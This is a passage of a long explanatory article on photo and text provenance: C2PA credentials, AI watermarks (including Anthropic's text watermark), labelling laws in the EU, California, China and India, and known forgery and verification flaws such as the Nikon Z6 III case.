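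The incentive also affects honest photographers. Someone who uses an AI tool to remove a lamp post from a real photograph may get an AI label because the editing program recorded the change. Deleting only that entry would break the signature, so the easiest way to avoid the label is to delete the whole credential, including the evidence that a camera took the picture. Penalties for AI marks therefore discourage people from keeping the records platforms would need to identify genuine photographs.

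A filter that let users hide AI content would strengthen this incentive. Most platforms don't offer one, although Pinterest and DeviantArt have limited settings that reduce how much AI content users see, according to AI Directory's summary of a report by The Verge.

### How much camera content is signed

According to Goedecke, the Pixel 10 was the only phone in mid-2026 that signed every photograph by default, and the iPhone did not. Samsung's Galaxy S25, released in 2025, attaches credentials to images changed with its AI tools but not to ordinary photographs.

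Most dedicated cameras that can sign pictures do not do so automatically, so a photographer may own one and still produce only unsigned pictures. Leica's M11-P, which in 2023 became the first camera to support Content Credentials, has a menu setting for them. Sony first offered its signing licence to news organisations.

Nobody has measured the share of all online photographs that carry a credential. In the FotoForensics count, about one image in 1,500 was signed, and the share on the wider web would have to be several hundred times higher for signed photographs to be common. Platforms find far more AI marks, as TikTok's 3 billion labels show.

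### Who already requires proof of origin

Some organisations demand evidence of a picture's origin before they accept it, but most use methods older than provenance credentials. World Press Photo, a photojournalism contest, asks photographers who reach its final stages for their original camera files. Its experts compare these with the entries and exclude altered pictures. In 2015 they disqualified about a fifth of the photographs that reached the penultimate round. The contest refuses photographers who cannot produce the original, but any digital camera can supply one, and the photographer doesn't need a certificate.

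Insurers come closer to requiring credentials. Truepic, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, sells them an inspection service. The insurer sends a customer a link for photographing the damaged car or roof. The service controls the capture and records the time and place, so the customer cannot submit an old picture from the phone's gallery. An insurer that requires this for a claim can still send an inspector if a customer has no suitable phone. It also has a contract with the customer, unlike a platform that receives a witness's video from a stranger.

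Stock libraries have relied on contributors' statements. Getty Images banned AI-generated submissions in 2022, while Adobe Stock accepted them if contributors labelled them. Neither rule required a camera credential.

American federal courts do not require a credential either, though one could support a photograph's authenticity. The party offering a photograph must produce enough evidence for a jury to find that it is what the party claims, and a witness who saw the scene can provide that evidence. Since December 2017, a qualified person can also certify in writing that a digital copy matches the original, usually by comparing hashes.

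### Verifying real media instead of detecting fakes

Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, wrote in a post about 2026 that "it will be more practical to fingerprint real media than fake media", according to Engadget's *Instagram chief*. He used "fingerprint" to mean cryptographic signing, not the similarity matching that C2PA calls a fingerprint, and he suggested that camera makers sign images at capture. Google's Pixel team holds a similar view.

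Instagram has a particular reason to look for an alternative, since it labelled only one in seven of the AI images in Indicator's March audit. But part of that failure came from not reading marks already in the files, which a software change could fix. Mosseri's argument is stronger for fakes whose makers remove the marks or use tools that never add them.

Verifying real media would also require Instagram to read and preserve credentials, and far more cameras to attach them. Mosseri has not proposed refusing unsigned pictures. In July 2026 he said Instagram should label AI content rather than filter it out, according to Stacked Marketer's *Platforms are drawing new lines around AI content and scam ads*.

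## Laws that require AI output to be marked, and whom they make the checker

The EU, California, China and India all have laws that require the makers of AI tools to mark what their tools produce. The laws differ on whether anyone has to look for the marks, and on what a platform risks by carrying unmarked items.

Suppose a river floods a railway station. A traveller photographs the water with an old phone and posts the picture. Someone who was not there generates a similar picture with a program that adds no AI mark, and posts it too. Neither file has a credential or a mark, so the platform receives both as unsigned content.

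### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers, the companies that offer an AI system under their own name, to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that machines can detect them. Deployers, the people and organisations that use AI professionally, must visibly label deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless somebody has reviewed its substance or an editor has control over it.

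According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a person who makes a deepfake privately and posts it on social media is not covered by the Act, while one who regularly earns money this way counts as a deployer. The company behind the program that generated the flood picture has broken the law if it offers the program in the EU, but the person who posted the picture has broken it only if the post was professional. The traveller has no obligations under the Act.

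Article 50 does not require platforms to check uploads, so both flood pictures can stay online. According to the law firm Covington, under the draft guidelines of May 2026 a platform that only passes on other people's content is not a deployer, because it has no authority over the AI system that made the content. The draft encouraged platforms to preserve marks and inform viewers.

The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce the serious risks that their services create, and it lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one possible measure. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. But the Act rules out any general duty to monitor what users post, and it entitles users to reasons and an appeal when a platform removes or demotes a post. If a large platform mistakenly refused the traveller's photograph, the traveller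 could contest the decision.

AI systems that were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. According to COBALT, a Baltic law firm, this grace period comes from an amending regulation that entered into force in July. The duty to label deepfakes visibly had no grace period, and nobody has to label content made before August. National authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and AI built into very large platforms. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

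### The Code of Practice and the guidelines

The Act requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. It doesn't prescribe a method, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. Six independent experts drafted the Code with input from more than 180 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026).

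Companies that sign the Code promise to mark images, sound, video and structured documents such as PDFs with both digitally signed, time-stamped metadata and an invisible watermark. The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC points out that no other technology fits its description of the metadata.

The Commission's guidelines of 20 July are looser, letting a provider rely on a single technique if it meets the Act's standards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). Content Credentials are therefore not compulsory in the EU. But a provider that has not signed the Code must find its own way to prove compliance, and the Commission warns that such providers may receive more requests for information. Around 190 companies and organisations had signed the Code by August, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

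Signatories must also offer a detection tool, normally for free, and agree by 2 February 2027 on a way for detectors to work across companies. At present, a platform that wanted to check an upload for watermarks would have to consult each AI company's tool. A common detector could make it easier to check every upload, but it would find only marked content.

The guidelines also set out which edits need a mark. Cropping slightly, correcting colours and removing dust spots or red eye are exempt as standard editing. Using AI to add or remove an object or a person is not exempt. The guidelines give pixelation and blurring as examples of standard editing, but they also list blurring a face among the changes that are too substantial for a second exemption. A newspaper that uses AI to hide a witness's face would probably qualify under the first exemption, but Orrick notes that the guidelines do not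 clarify how the two lists fit together.

### One mark for many kinds of writing

Text in a chat window or on a web page has no file structure that could hold metadata, so the Code calls only for a watermark. Passages of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) or fewer are exempt because current methods cannot mark them reliably.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a watermarking method that Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several suitable candidates. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" would fit, and the program normally uses a random number to choose. With watermarking, a secret key and the preceding few words determine the choice instead. Anyone with the key can later check whether a text's word choices match the key more often than they would by chance.

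A simplified example shows why length matters. Suppose the key scores each candidate word 0 or 1, depending on the words before it. About half the words in a person's own writing would score 1, while in watermarked text the share might be 60%. In passages with 25 scored words, about one human text in five would reach 60% by chance. With 400 scored words, about one in 25,000 would.

Some writers object to watermarking itself. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) calls it a form of steganography, hiding a message inside something else. Anthropic replies that the watermark never makes Claude choose a word it would not otherwise have considered. It cites Google DeepMind's tests, in which users of the Gemini chatbot rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally, and raters who compared the two side by side saw no difference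 in quality. The tests are good evidence that readers will not notice the watermark, but they don't address a writer's objection to having any hidden signal in their prose.

The more serious criticism is that the same mark covers very different uses. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) gives the example of a press office that uses Claude only to clean up, translate or format a release its staff drafted. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* argues that a label meaning "some AI was used" inevitably groups people who write in a second language, and some disabled people, with those who use AI to deceive.

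Anthropic concedes that the watermark shows Claude was probably involved but cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited. Light proofreading usually changes too few words to leave a detectable mark. Translation is different, because Claude chooses every word. If a nurse writes a job application in Turkish and asks Claude to translate it, the English version has the same mark as an application Claude invented.

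The visible label, by contrast, is not required on an article that AI wrote from start to finish if a named person signs it off (The Next Web, *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, 2026). According to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), news organisations that have signed the Code may rely on their existing editorial procedures for this exemption. The visible label indicates that nobody has taken responsibility for a text, while the hidden mark records which tool produced it. Problems arise when somebody uses the hidden mark to judge the writer.

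For now, few people can check text for a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* limits detection to organisations such as regulators, police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and to some business customers. The Code allows this restriction while text detection remains unreliable. The restriction prevents employers and websites without access from automatically refusing marked text, but it also means a university could check a student's essay when the student could not.

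A text watermark could therefore support a rule against accepting marked writing, but the rule would mostly catch people who had no reason to hide their use of AI, because completely rewriting a passage removes the mark. CREATe, a British copyright research centre, reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer has already released a tool that he says removes it from Claude's text. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* welcomes the marks but argues that society first needs a shared understanding of what they mean.

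The dispute extends beyond Europe because Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide. Anthropic says it has no durable way to limit the watermark to one region.

### California's AB 853, clause by clause

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that make image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden mark in the output and to offer a free tool for checking it. The mark gives the company's name, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. The requirement does not cover text. AB 853, which became law in October 2025, delayed the Act's start to 2 August 2026 and added duties for platforms, sites that host AI models, and makers of cameras.

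California changed the law again on 30 September 2026 with SB 1000, which took effect immediately. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so even small developers must now mark output if people in California can use their systems. Developers no longer have to offer users a visible label, but they must still include the hidden mark.

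The 2025 law, in AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025), defines a large online platform as a social network, file-sharing service, stand-alone search engine or mass messaging service with more than two million monthly users. A messaging service counts as mass messaging if it lets a user send content to more than 100 people at once.

From 1 January 2027, a large platform must detect whether content carries provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard. It must show users whether such data is available, which AI system or recording device made the content, and whether there is a digital signature. It must also let users inspect the data on the platform, through a link, or by downloading a copy that still contains it. It may not knowingly strip the data or signature, as far as keeping them is technically feasible.

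Instagram, which ignored Content Credentials in the March 2026 audit, will probably have to read them. LinkedIn will have to keep the record in the copy that readers see, or show that it cannot. The ban on stripping protects only digital signatures and data that cannot reasonably be linked to a particular user, so a platform may still delete a photographer's home address from the metadata.

None of these duties depends on what the check finds. The platform clause does not make provenance data a condition of distribution, so a platform may carry both flood pictures although neither has any. The clause could still influence how people see unsigned pictures, because platforms have to tell users whether provenance data is available. If they put a notice on every item, users will see "none available" on most genuine photographs. Platforms could avoid this by showing a notice only where a record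 exists, which seems a reasonable way to comply.

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act*, a Senate floor analysis of the bill, records that amendments in September 2025 removed several of the requirements for platforms and device makers.

From 1 January 2027, a site that offers the code or weights of generative AI systems for download may not knowingly make available a system that omits the required marks. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The rule makes the marks a condition of distribution. It applies whether or not the site charges, so it covers public model libraries such as Hugging Face.

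SB 1000 probably extended this hosting rule to many more generators. Previously, a hobbyist's image generator with a few thousand users did not have to mark its output, so a site could host it without breaking the rule. The Build, a technical blog, argued in August that most coverage treated SB 1000 as a bill about labelling deepfakes and missed its effect on people who work on open models.

Open models are also the hardest to mark. Stable Diffusion, the image generator Stability AI released in 2022, added its watermark in a separate step that users could switch off by deleting a line of code. Researchers at Meta later trained a watermark into the part of the model that produces the image, but further training can remove it. California requires a mark that is permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. If courts apply that standard strictly to open models, hosting sites may have to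 refuse many of them.

The word "knowingly" weakens the clause. A site that has never examined a model may not know that the model omits the mark, so the site has a reason not to look. Once somebody reports the model, the site knows, and the safe response is to take the model down.

From 1 January 2028, makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must give users the option of including a hidden record of the manufacturer, the device and the time in what they capture. Devices must embed this record by default. The duty covers only devices first produced for sale in California from that date, and only as far as compliance is technically feasible and follows widely adopted standards. Older devices remain lawful, and platforms do not have to ask why pictures taken on them have no record.

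The penalty is $5,000 per violation. For AI companies, platforms and device makers, each day counts as a separate violation, so a platform that failed in one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million. The daily rule does not mention sites that host models. Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that only public authorities can sue, so a photographer whose credential a platform stripped cannot claim damages under this law.

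### China: a label for suspicion

China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since 1 September 2025. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies. AI services must put a hidden label in a file's metadata containing the provider's name or code and a number for the item. They must also add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public. A user may ask for a version without the visible label, but the service must then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

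Platforms have to check uploads for signs of AI, and the label depends on what they find.

| What the platform finds | What it must tell viewers |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the item as AI-generated | The item is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares AI use | The item may be AI-generated |
| Neither, but a visible AI label or other traces of generation | The item is suspected of being AI-generated |

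Platforms must also add their own details to the metadata of labelled items and remind users to declare AI content, which users are required to do. The measures forbid anyone to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide labels, or to supply tools for doing so, which would cover a program that strips watermarks.

Under the Chinese rules, the platform should label the generated flood picture as suspected AI if it detects traces of generation. The traveller's photograph needs no label unless the detector wrongly finds such traces. For content, the rules require at most a label, so the platform doesn't have to refuse either picture. A missing mark alone doesn't require a label, because the platform needs some positive sign of AI.

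App stores face a stricter rule. Before listing an app, they must ask whether it generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling arrangements. Like California's hosting clause, this rule sets a condition for distributing software, but it applies to finished apps and requires the store to check.

China's AI labelling measures set no fines. Regulators instead penalize violations under other laws, including those on cybersecurity, and the penalty depends on the law used. In early 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced action against thousands of accounts over misleading, unlabelled AI content. Platforms can therefore have reason to remove a post even though the measures require only a label.

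### India: a declaration before posting

India's government amended its rules for online services on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later, according to Bar and Bench, an Indian legal news site. They cover synthetic sound, images and video that appear authentic and portray people or events as if they were real. According to Chambers, a legal directory, services that create such material must label it prominently and embed permanent metadata, or another provenance mechanism, with a unique identifier, and may not let users remove either.

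Social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask users whether their content is synthetic, verify the answer by technical means, and label the content if it is synthetic. These duties apply before the content goes live, according to the legal publisher SCC Online (2026).

The traveller therefore cannot post the photograph of the station without making a declaration, which is formally a condition of distribution. But the declaration is free, works on any phone and needs no credential, so almost everyone could meet it. The technical check matters more. If the platform's detector wrongly classifies the photograph as synthetic, it will appear with an AI label. If the other person falsely declares the generated picture to be real and the detector misses it, the picture will appear without a label.

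India's rule is stronger than China's because of its sanction. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act protects platforms from liability for what users post if they exercise due diligence. A platform fails this condition if it knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic content that breaks the rules. It can then lose its protection, and somebody harmed by a post may be able to sue the platform as well as the poster. The rules set no fixed fine for this.

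The rules also shortened the time for removing illegal content to three hours when a court or the government orders the removal, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The deadline for intimate images is two hours.

India's rule does not require a camera credential, but a valid one would help a platform that has to verify a user's statement that a picture is real. Checking a signature costs less than running a detector and is easier to defend in court. The rule therefore gives platforms a stronger legal reason to favour signed photographs than any other law described here.

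### Bills in the US Congress

No American federal law requires platforms to check for AI marks. The COPIED Act, which senators reintroduced in April 2025, would apply part of California's approach nationwide. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would develop provenance standards, makers of AI tools would have to let users attach provenance information, and large platforms could not remove it. Unlike California's law, the bill would let the owners of content sue. It would not require anyone to refuse content that lacks a provenance record.

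The Deepfake Liability Act, which two members of the House introduced in December 2025, is closer to India's approach. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American platforms from liability for their users' posts. The bill would make that protection depend on platforms taking reasonable steps against abusive deepfakes and cyberstalking. It targets harmful content rather than missing marks, but it would give platforms a similar reason for caution.

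Both bills will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they pass first, though they could be reintroduced. Some members of Congress also want a federal AI law to override state laws, which could remove California's restriction on AI models.

### How liability can turn a label into a refusal

A platform that may be punished for carrying unlabelled AI content has to decide what to do with items it is unsure about. Let q be the chance that an item is AI-made, F the legal cost the platform expects from carrying an unlabelled AI item, and R what it earns from carrying an item. If it can only carry or refuse, refusal is cheaper when

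q × F > R

Suppose an ordinary post earns the platform one cent, and one in 5,000 unlabelled AI items leads to a $5,000 penalty. The expected penalty per unlabelled AI item, F, is then one dollar, and the platform should refuse anything with more than a 1% chance of being AI-made.

Labelling laws normally offer a third choice, labelling the item and carrying it. If a mistaken label costs the platform half a cent in annoyance and complaints, labelling is cheaper than refusing, and the platform should label everything with more than about a 0.5% chance of being AI-made. The main danger then is overlabelling. The traveller's photograph would stay up with a notice casting doubt on it, and viewers would soon learn to ignore such notices. China's category of suspected AI content encourages overlabelling because a platform can use it without being certain.

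Platforms have more reason to refuse an item when labelling it does not remove the legal risk. A realistic deepfake may also be defamatory or break election law, and a platform with three hours to decide has little time to find out. Platforms also have more reason to refuse an item when checking it costs more than it earns. They could then refuse posts from new accounts, or ask those accounts for something easy to check, such as a credential. A labelling duty could in this way lead platforms to require credentials, even though no lawmaker had asked for that.

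India's rules contain both risks. They also let a platform keep its legal protection when it removes material to comply, including with automated tools, even if it removes too much. The requirement that a platform act "knowingly" limits the risk, but a platform can gain that knowledge from its own detector. A platform that carried an unlabelled picture after its software rated it 60% likely to be synthetic would be in a weaker position than one whose software found nothing.

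California's hosting clause has a similar imbalance. A site cannot satisfy it by labelling an unmarked model, and it may earn nothing from a hobbyist's free upload. The site therefore loses almost nothing by deleting the model, but risks a $5,000 penalty if it keeps it. The platform clause does not push platforms to delete unmarked pictures, because carrying them is not a violation.

Older laws on illegal content provide evidence that platforms respond this way. In 2011 the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, sent deliberately flawed removal requests to seven online services under an earlier version of India's rules. Six removed more content than the requests justified. The sample was tiny, but the legal incentive was nearly the same as today's. India's Supreme Court narrowed the rules in 2015, partly because companies such as Google could not be expected to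 judge millions of complaints. Since then, platforms have generally had to act only on an order from a court or the government. The 2026 duty to verify declarations returns some of that judgement to platforms.

The United States has a clearer case of a platform refusing lawful content. In 2018 Congress removed part of platforms' protection for content that promotes prostitution or sex trafficking. Days after the vote, the classified advertising site Craigslist closed its whole American personals section, where most advertisements were lawful, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Copyright law has had a milder effect. In 2016 Jennifer Urban and colleagues at Berkeley and Columbia reported that almost 30% of a sample drawn from over 100 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google Search, were of questionable validity.

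By contrast, Facebook and YouTube left most reported posts online under a German law that critics expected to cause mass deletion. The law, which took full effect in 2018, threatened social networks with fines of up to 50 million euros if they systematically failed to remove illegal posts. In the first half of that year, Facebook removed 21% of the posts that users reported under the law, and YouTube removed 27%. These shares don't measure how many removals were mistaken. The platforms had up to seven days for cases that were not obvious, and they did not face fines for a single wrong decision.

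Short deadlines and liability for individual items therefore seem more dangerous than large fines. Since May 2026, the American Take It Down Act of 2025 has required platforms to remove intimate images, including deepfakes, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and it protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith. The risk to lawful images may be acceptable when it helps stop a severe harm. But if the same incentives applied to every picture without a mark, platforms would take down the traveller's photograph.

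### The four laws compared

| | EU | California | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must mark | AI providers; professional users label deepfakes and some text | AI providers; makers of new cameras from 2028 | AI services; users must declare AI content | Services that create synthetic media |
| Who must check | Nobody under Article 50; the largest platforms must reduce risks under a separate law | Large platforms from 2027, for standard provenance data | Platforms, for metadata and signs of AI; app stores, for labelling | Large platforms, which must verify each user's declaration |
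| What happens to unmarked content | It circulates | It circulates | It circulates, with a label if the platform suspects AI | It circulates after a declaration, with a label if found synthetic |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | $5,000 per violation, counted daily for most companies | Depends on the other laws that regulators apply | Possible loss of protection from liability for users' posts |
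| Gate on content | None | None | None | A declaration, but no credential |
| Gate on software | AI systems must meet the marking rules before sale | Sites may not knowingly host models that omit marks | App stores must check labelling before listing | Tools must label and embed metadata |

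## What a signature requirement would miss and what it would wrongly refuse

None of these laws requires a platform to refuse a picture that has no credential, but a platform could adopt that rule itself. It would then mistakenly accept deceptive content that has a valid credential and refuse genuine content that has none. Since 2025, researchers and photographers have found many ways for both mistakes to happen.

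### Genuine cameras, false pictures

Someone can get a fake image signed without hacking anything, by displaying it on a screen and photographing it with a signing camera. In September 2026 Apple announced Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro. The phone signs the pixel data at the sensor, and Apple's servers develop the picture and add Apple's own signature. Gregory (2026) quotes Apple's promise that people can verify "exactly what the camera sensor saw" in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*. According to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026), developers objected that the camera might have been pointed at a screen.

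Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* offers a partial answer by checking that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* that, as of December 2026, the check works for still pictures but not for video, and that individual photographers need a licence and a compatible camera. A platform could not safely refuse every picture that failed the check, because an honest photograph of a poster or a leaked document has a flat subject too.

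Photographing a screen can also fool AI detectors. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Tencent, compares detectors on a test set that includes re-digitized images, which are images captured a second time. One detector scored 89.6% overall but 64.3% on the re-digitized images, and another fell from 79.4% to 1.4%. Photographing a screen might therefore defeat both checks on a platform that combined signatures with a detector.

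No camera check helps against a genuine photograph with a false caption. The credential's date might expose an old picture presented as new, but only if the date is reliable. Some harms have little to do with whether a picture is authentic. Young and colleagues report that Microsoft staff considered 14 kinds of harm, including harassment, blackmail and phishing, and expected little benefit from credentials, watermarks or fingerprints for some of them.

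### The Nikon Z6 III

Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organisations and creators whose work has to be highly trustworthy. Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported a flaw found by Adam Horshack, a photographer who owned the camera. The Z6 III can combine several exposures into one picture, and it signed the result even when part of the picture came from a camera without credentials. Nikon suspended its credential service on 5 September.

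Horshack then got his camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner. The signed file was a direct digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of a screen, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The suspension had stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already held one could keep signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's online service.

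Nikon therefore emailed registered users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch, including those of users who had not exploited the flaw. It wrote that the credentials on their existing pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". A photojournalist who had used the service as intended could sign genuine pictures again with an editing program, but the new signature could not prove that a camera had captured them.

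Horshack found that the forgeries continued to pass because the available checking tools did not, by default, look up whether a certificate had been revoked. When he turned the lookup on, his forged pictures failed. He asked the developers of one common tool to change the default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the forged images.

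In April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues showed that the problem had outlasted the news coverage. Adobe's checker reported the signature on a forged Nikon picture as valid, and a second checker reported it as invalid. Neither mentioned the revocation. (They date the revocation to November 2025, although PetaPixel reported Nikon's emails in September.)

A platform that required credentials at the time would have accepted the flying pug with its revocation lookup off. Turning the lookup on would have made it refuse the pug, but also every honest picture signed by a Z6 III.

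### A forged photograph from the strongest app

Google's Pixel Camera holds C2PA's highest assurance level, so it should be harder to abuse than Nikon's first attempt. But in August 2026 Buchanan published an AI-generated image that the public Verify site accepted as an unedited photograph from that app, and a video that YouTube wrongly described as captured with a camera (*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, 2026). He argues that the underlying weakness lies partly in the hardware, so Google cannot realistically fix phones people already own.

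Buchanan is a harsh critic of C2PA, but his examples are public and anyone can test them. They show that forgery is possible at the highest level, but not how common it is. Forgery would probably spread if distribution required a signature, as signed malware did once certificates became valuable.

### Five security goals

The Nikon picture was one example in a broader study by Golaszewski and colleagues, who examined the C2PA standard, several checkers and an early version of the Conformance Program. They also modelled the core protocols mathematically to test whether a signer and a checker could reach different conclusions about the same file. They identify two security goals that C2PA claims to meet and add three that they consider essential for any provenance system.

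| Goal | Whose goal | What should happen | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | C2PA's | A checker detects tampering with the record | Checkers accept records signed with keys known to be compromised |
| Weak file integrity | C2PA's | A checker detects changes to the protected parts of the file | Fails for the same reason |
| Time-stamp agreement | The researchers' | Signer and checker agree on the time of signing | Somebody can replace the time-stamp unnoticed, because nothing in the signed data refers to it |
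| Checker consistency | The researchers' | Checkers with the same rules and trust lists agree | Conforming checkers contradicted each other about the same picture |
| Strong file integrity | The researchers' | A checker detects a change anywhere in the file | The standard lets signers leave parts unprotected |

The first two failures require an attacker with a compromised key, and the researchers accept that the underlying cryptography is sound. "Fails" here has the strict security-engineering meaning that at least one way to defeat the goal exists. Credentials can still be useful as labels despite occasional failures of this kind, but requiring them for distribution gives people a reason to look for them.

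C2PA chose to leave the gap over revoked certificates. Its standard makes the lookup optional to protect privacy, because the permitted method asks the certificate authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal which signer's work somebody is viewing. The researchers would make the lookup compulsory but let checkers download a list of all revoked certificates, a method that reveals much less but that the standard forbids.

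Parts of a file are also left unprotected for privacy, so that a photographer can delete a location later. But Pixel 10 Pro photographs kept their location there, and the researchers replaced it with a false one that a conforming checker displayed without a warning. In October 2026, Buchanan similarly used unprotected data to publish a picture of winning lottery numbers with a credential dated hours before the draw (*How to Hack Time, With C2PA*, 2026). A platform therefore could not rely on signing dates to catch old war footage posted by a capable deceiver.

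Because the Conformance Program relied mostly on the makers' own reports, the researchers recommend independent audits. They also recommend mandatory revocation checks, time-stamps that nobody can swap, and protection for the whole file.

### C2PA's answer

C2PA does not appear to have published a direct reply to the April analysis. According to the researchers, version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of their suggestions, but version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

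C2PA's existing general position answers only a few of the criticisms. In its security guidance, C2PA concedes that the standard offers no protection against somebody removing a record completely, and describes its aim as preventing unauthorized tampering. That addresses the complaint about stripping. But most of the April findings concern files that still have a record, and they cast doubt on whether C2PA achieves its aim.

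C2PA also says it writes specifications for people who choose to use them, and others decide how to build products on them. That is a fair reply to the Nikon flaw, which was Nikon's mistake, but not to the problem with revocation, because a checker that accepted the flying pug months later could still be following C2PA's rules. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that checkers could follow the rules and still reach different results, and a photographer whose picture was refused would have no way of knowing which result was right.

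### Genuine content that would fail the check

An honest picture can fail a signature check for at least seven reasons, and the person posting it can seldom do anything about them at the time.

| Cause | What the checker finds | What the poster can do |
|---|---|---|
| A platform or messaging app stripped the record | No record | Go back to the original file, if it still exists |
| The picture is a screenshot | No record | Find the original |
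| The picture is older than signing cameras | No record | Nothing that would prove capture |
| The device cannot sign | No record | Buy another device, for future pictures only |
| Somebody edited it in a program that ignores credentials | No record, or one that no longer matches | Repeat the edit in an approved program |
| The signer's certificate expired | A signature that some checkers reject | Usually nothing |
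| The issuer revoked the certificate | Valid or invalid, depending on the checker | Nothing |

A forger who alters a signed picture and a volunteer who crops one in old software both leave a file that no longer matches its signature, so a signature requirement would treat the two files alike.

Even official records can fail a signature check once their certificates expire. In a pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State, who oversees the state's elections, a signed image passed in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Many records must be kept longer than that. Federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, and broadcasters must keep records of political advertisements for two years. Newspapers' archives face the same problem with the legacy certificates that C2PA froze in January 2026.

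Apple's new camera mode will not quickly reduce the number of devices that cannot sign, because it comes with the iPhone 18 Pro and older iPhones remain in use. The mode also relies on Apple's signature, so a platform would have to decide whether to trust Apple as well as the authorities on C2PA's list. If it did not trust Apple, it could turn away the owner of a new iPhone who had cryptographic proof of capture.

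There are few measurements of how many photographs carry credentials, but if the FotoForensics count is even roughly typical, a platform that required them now would refuse more than 99.9% of genuine photographs.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for how many signed pictures still have their credentials when they reach a reader. Jia and colleagues propose a suitable measure called durability, the probability that a checker can still read a signal after the processing it is likely to undergo on the way. If durability is 0.9 at each step, 73% of records survive three steps and 59% survive five.

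### Reversal attacks

Stripping the credentials from a real picture makes it look like one with no recorded history. An attacker can also make a real picture look artificial or an artificial one look real, which Young and colleagues call a reversal attack.

Someone can take a genuine photograph and have an AI tool make a trivial change, which the tool truthfully records. A checker that displays only "AI-modified" then leads viewers to dismiss a real event, although nobody has forged anything. A platform that refused AI-marked pictures would reject this copy, and if it also blocked close matches, it could reject the original too.

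Young and colleagues propose that checkers show which region of a picture changed, with a small copy of the picture before the edit. A viewer could then see that an AI tool had altered a patch of sky but not the people. This helps viewers who look, but an automatic gate acts on the mark before any viewer can. Young and colleagues also suggest that photographers could one day store their signed records in a shared database, so that the camera's earlier record would be available if someone disputed the picture.

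Conversely, a deceiver can remove the marks from an AI image and give it a record that claims a camera took it. The defence is a trust list whose managers act quickly when somebody reports a stolen or abused key. Nikon reported its problem quickly, but the forged pictures still passed verification.

A third version changes only the date or place in a picture's ordinary, unsigned metadata. Young and colleagues worry that laws such as California's requirement for 2027 could make this easier, because platforms required to display any provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard may show metadata that anyone can edit. They advise platforms to distinguish signed from unsigned data.

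### When a result deserves high confidence

Young and colleagues also worked out which results a checker should believe. They assumed that a secure online service had made and signed a file, and had linked its credential, watermark and fingerprint to stored copies. They then listed what a checker might find after various attacks and errors, and arrived at 60 combinations. Twenty justify high confidence, and these reduce to two situations:

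1. The credential is present and valid, and its hash matches the file.
2. The credential is missing, but a watermark leads to a stored copy of it, and the hash in that copy matches the file.

The second situation helps when a file has lost its credential but is otherwise unchanged. It does not help when a social network has shrunk a picture. The watermark may still lead to the right credential, but the changed pixels no longer match the hash, so confidence drops to low. Linking credentials to watermarks therefore helps investigators find a picture's history, but it does much less to prevent the most common kind of wrongful refusal than it first appears to.

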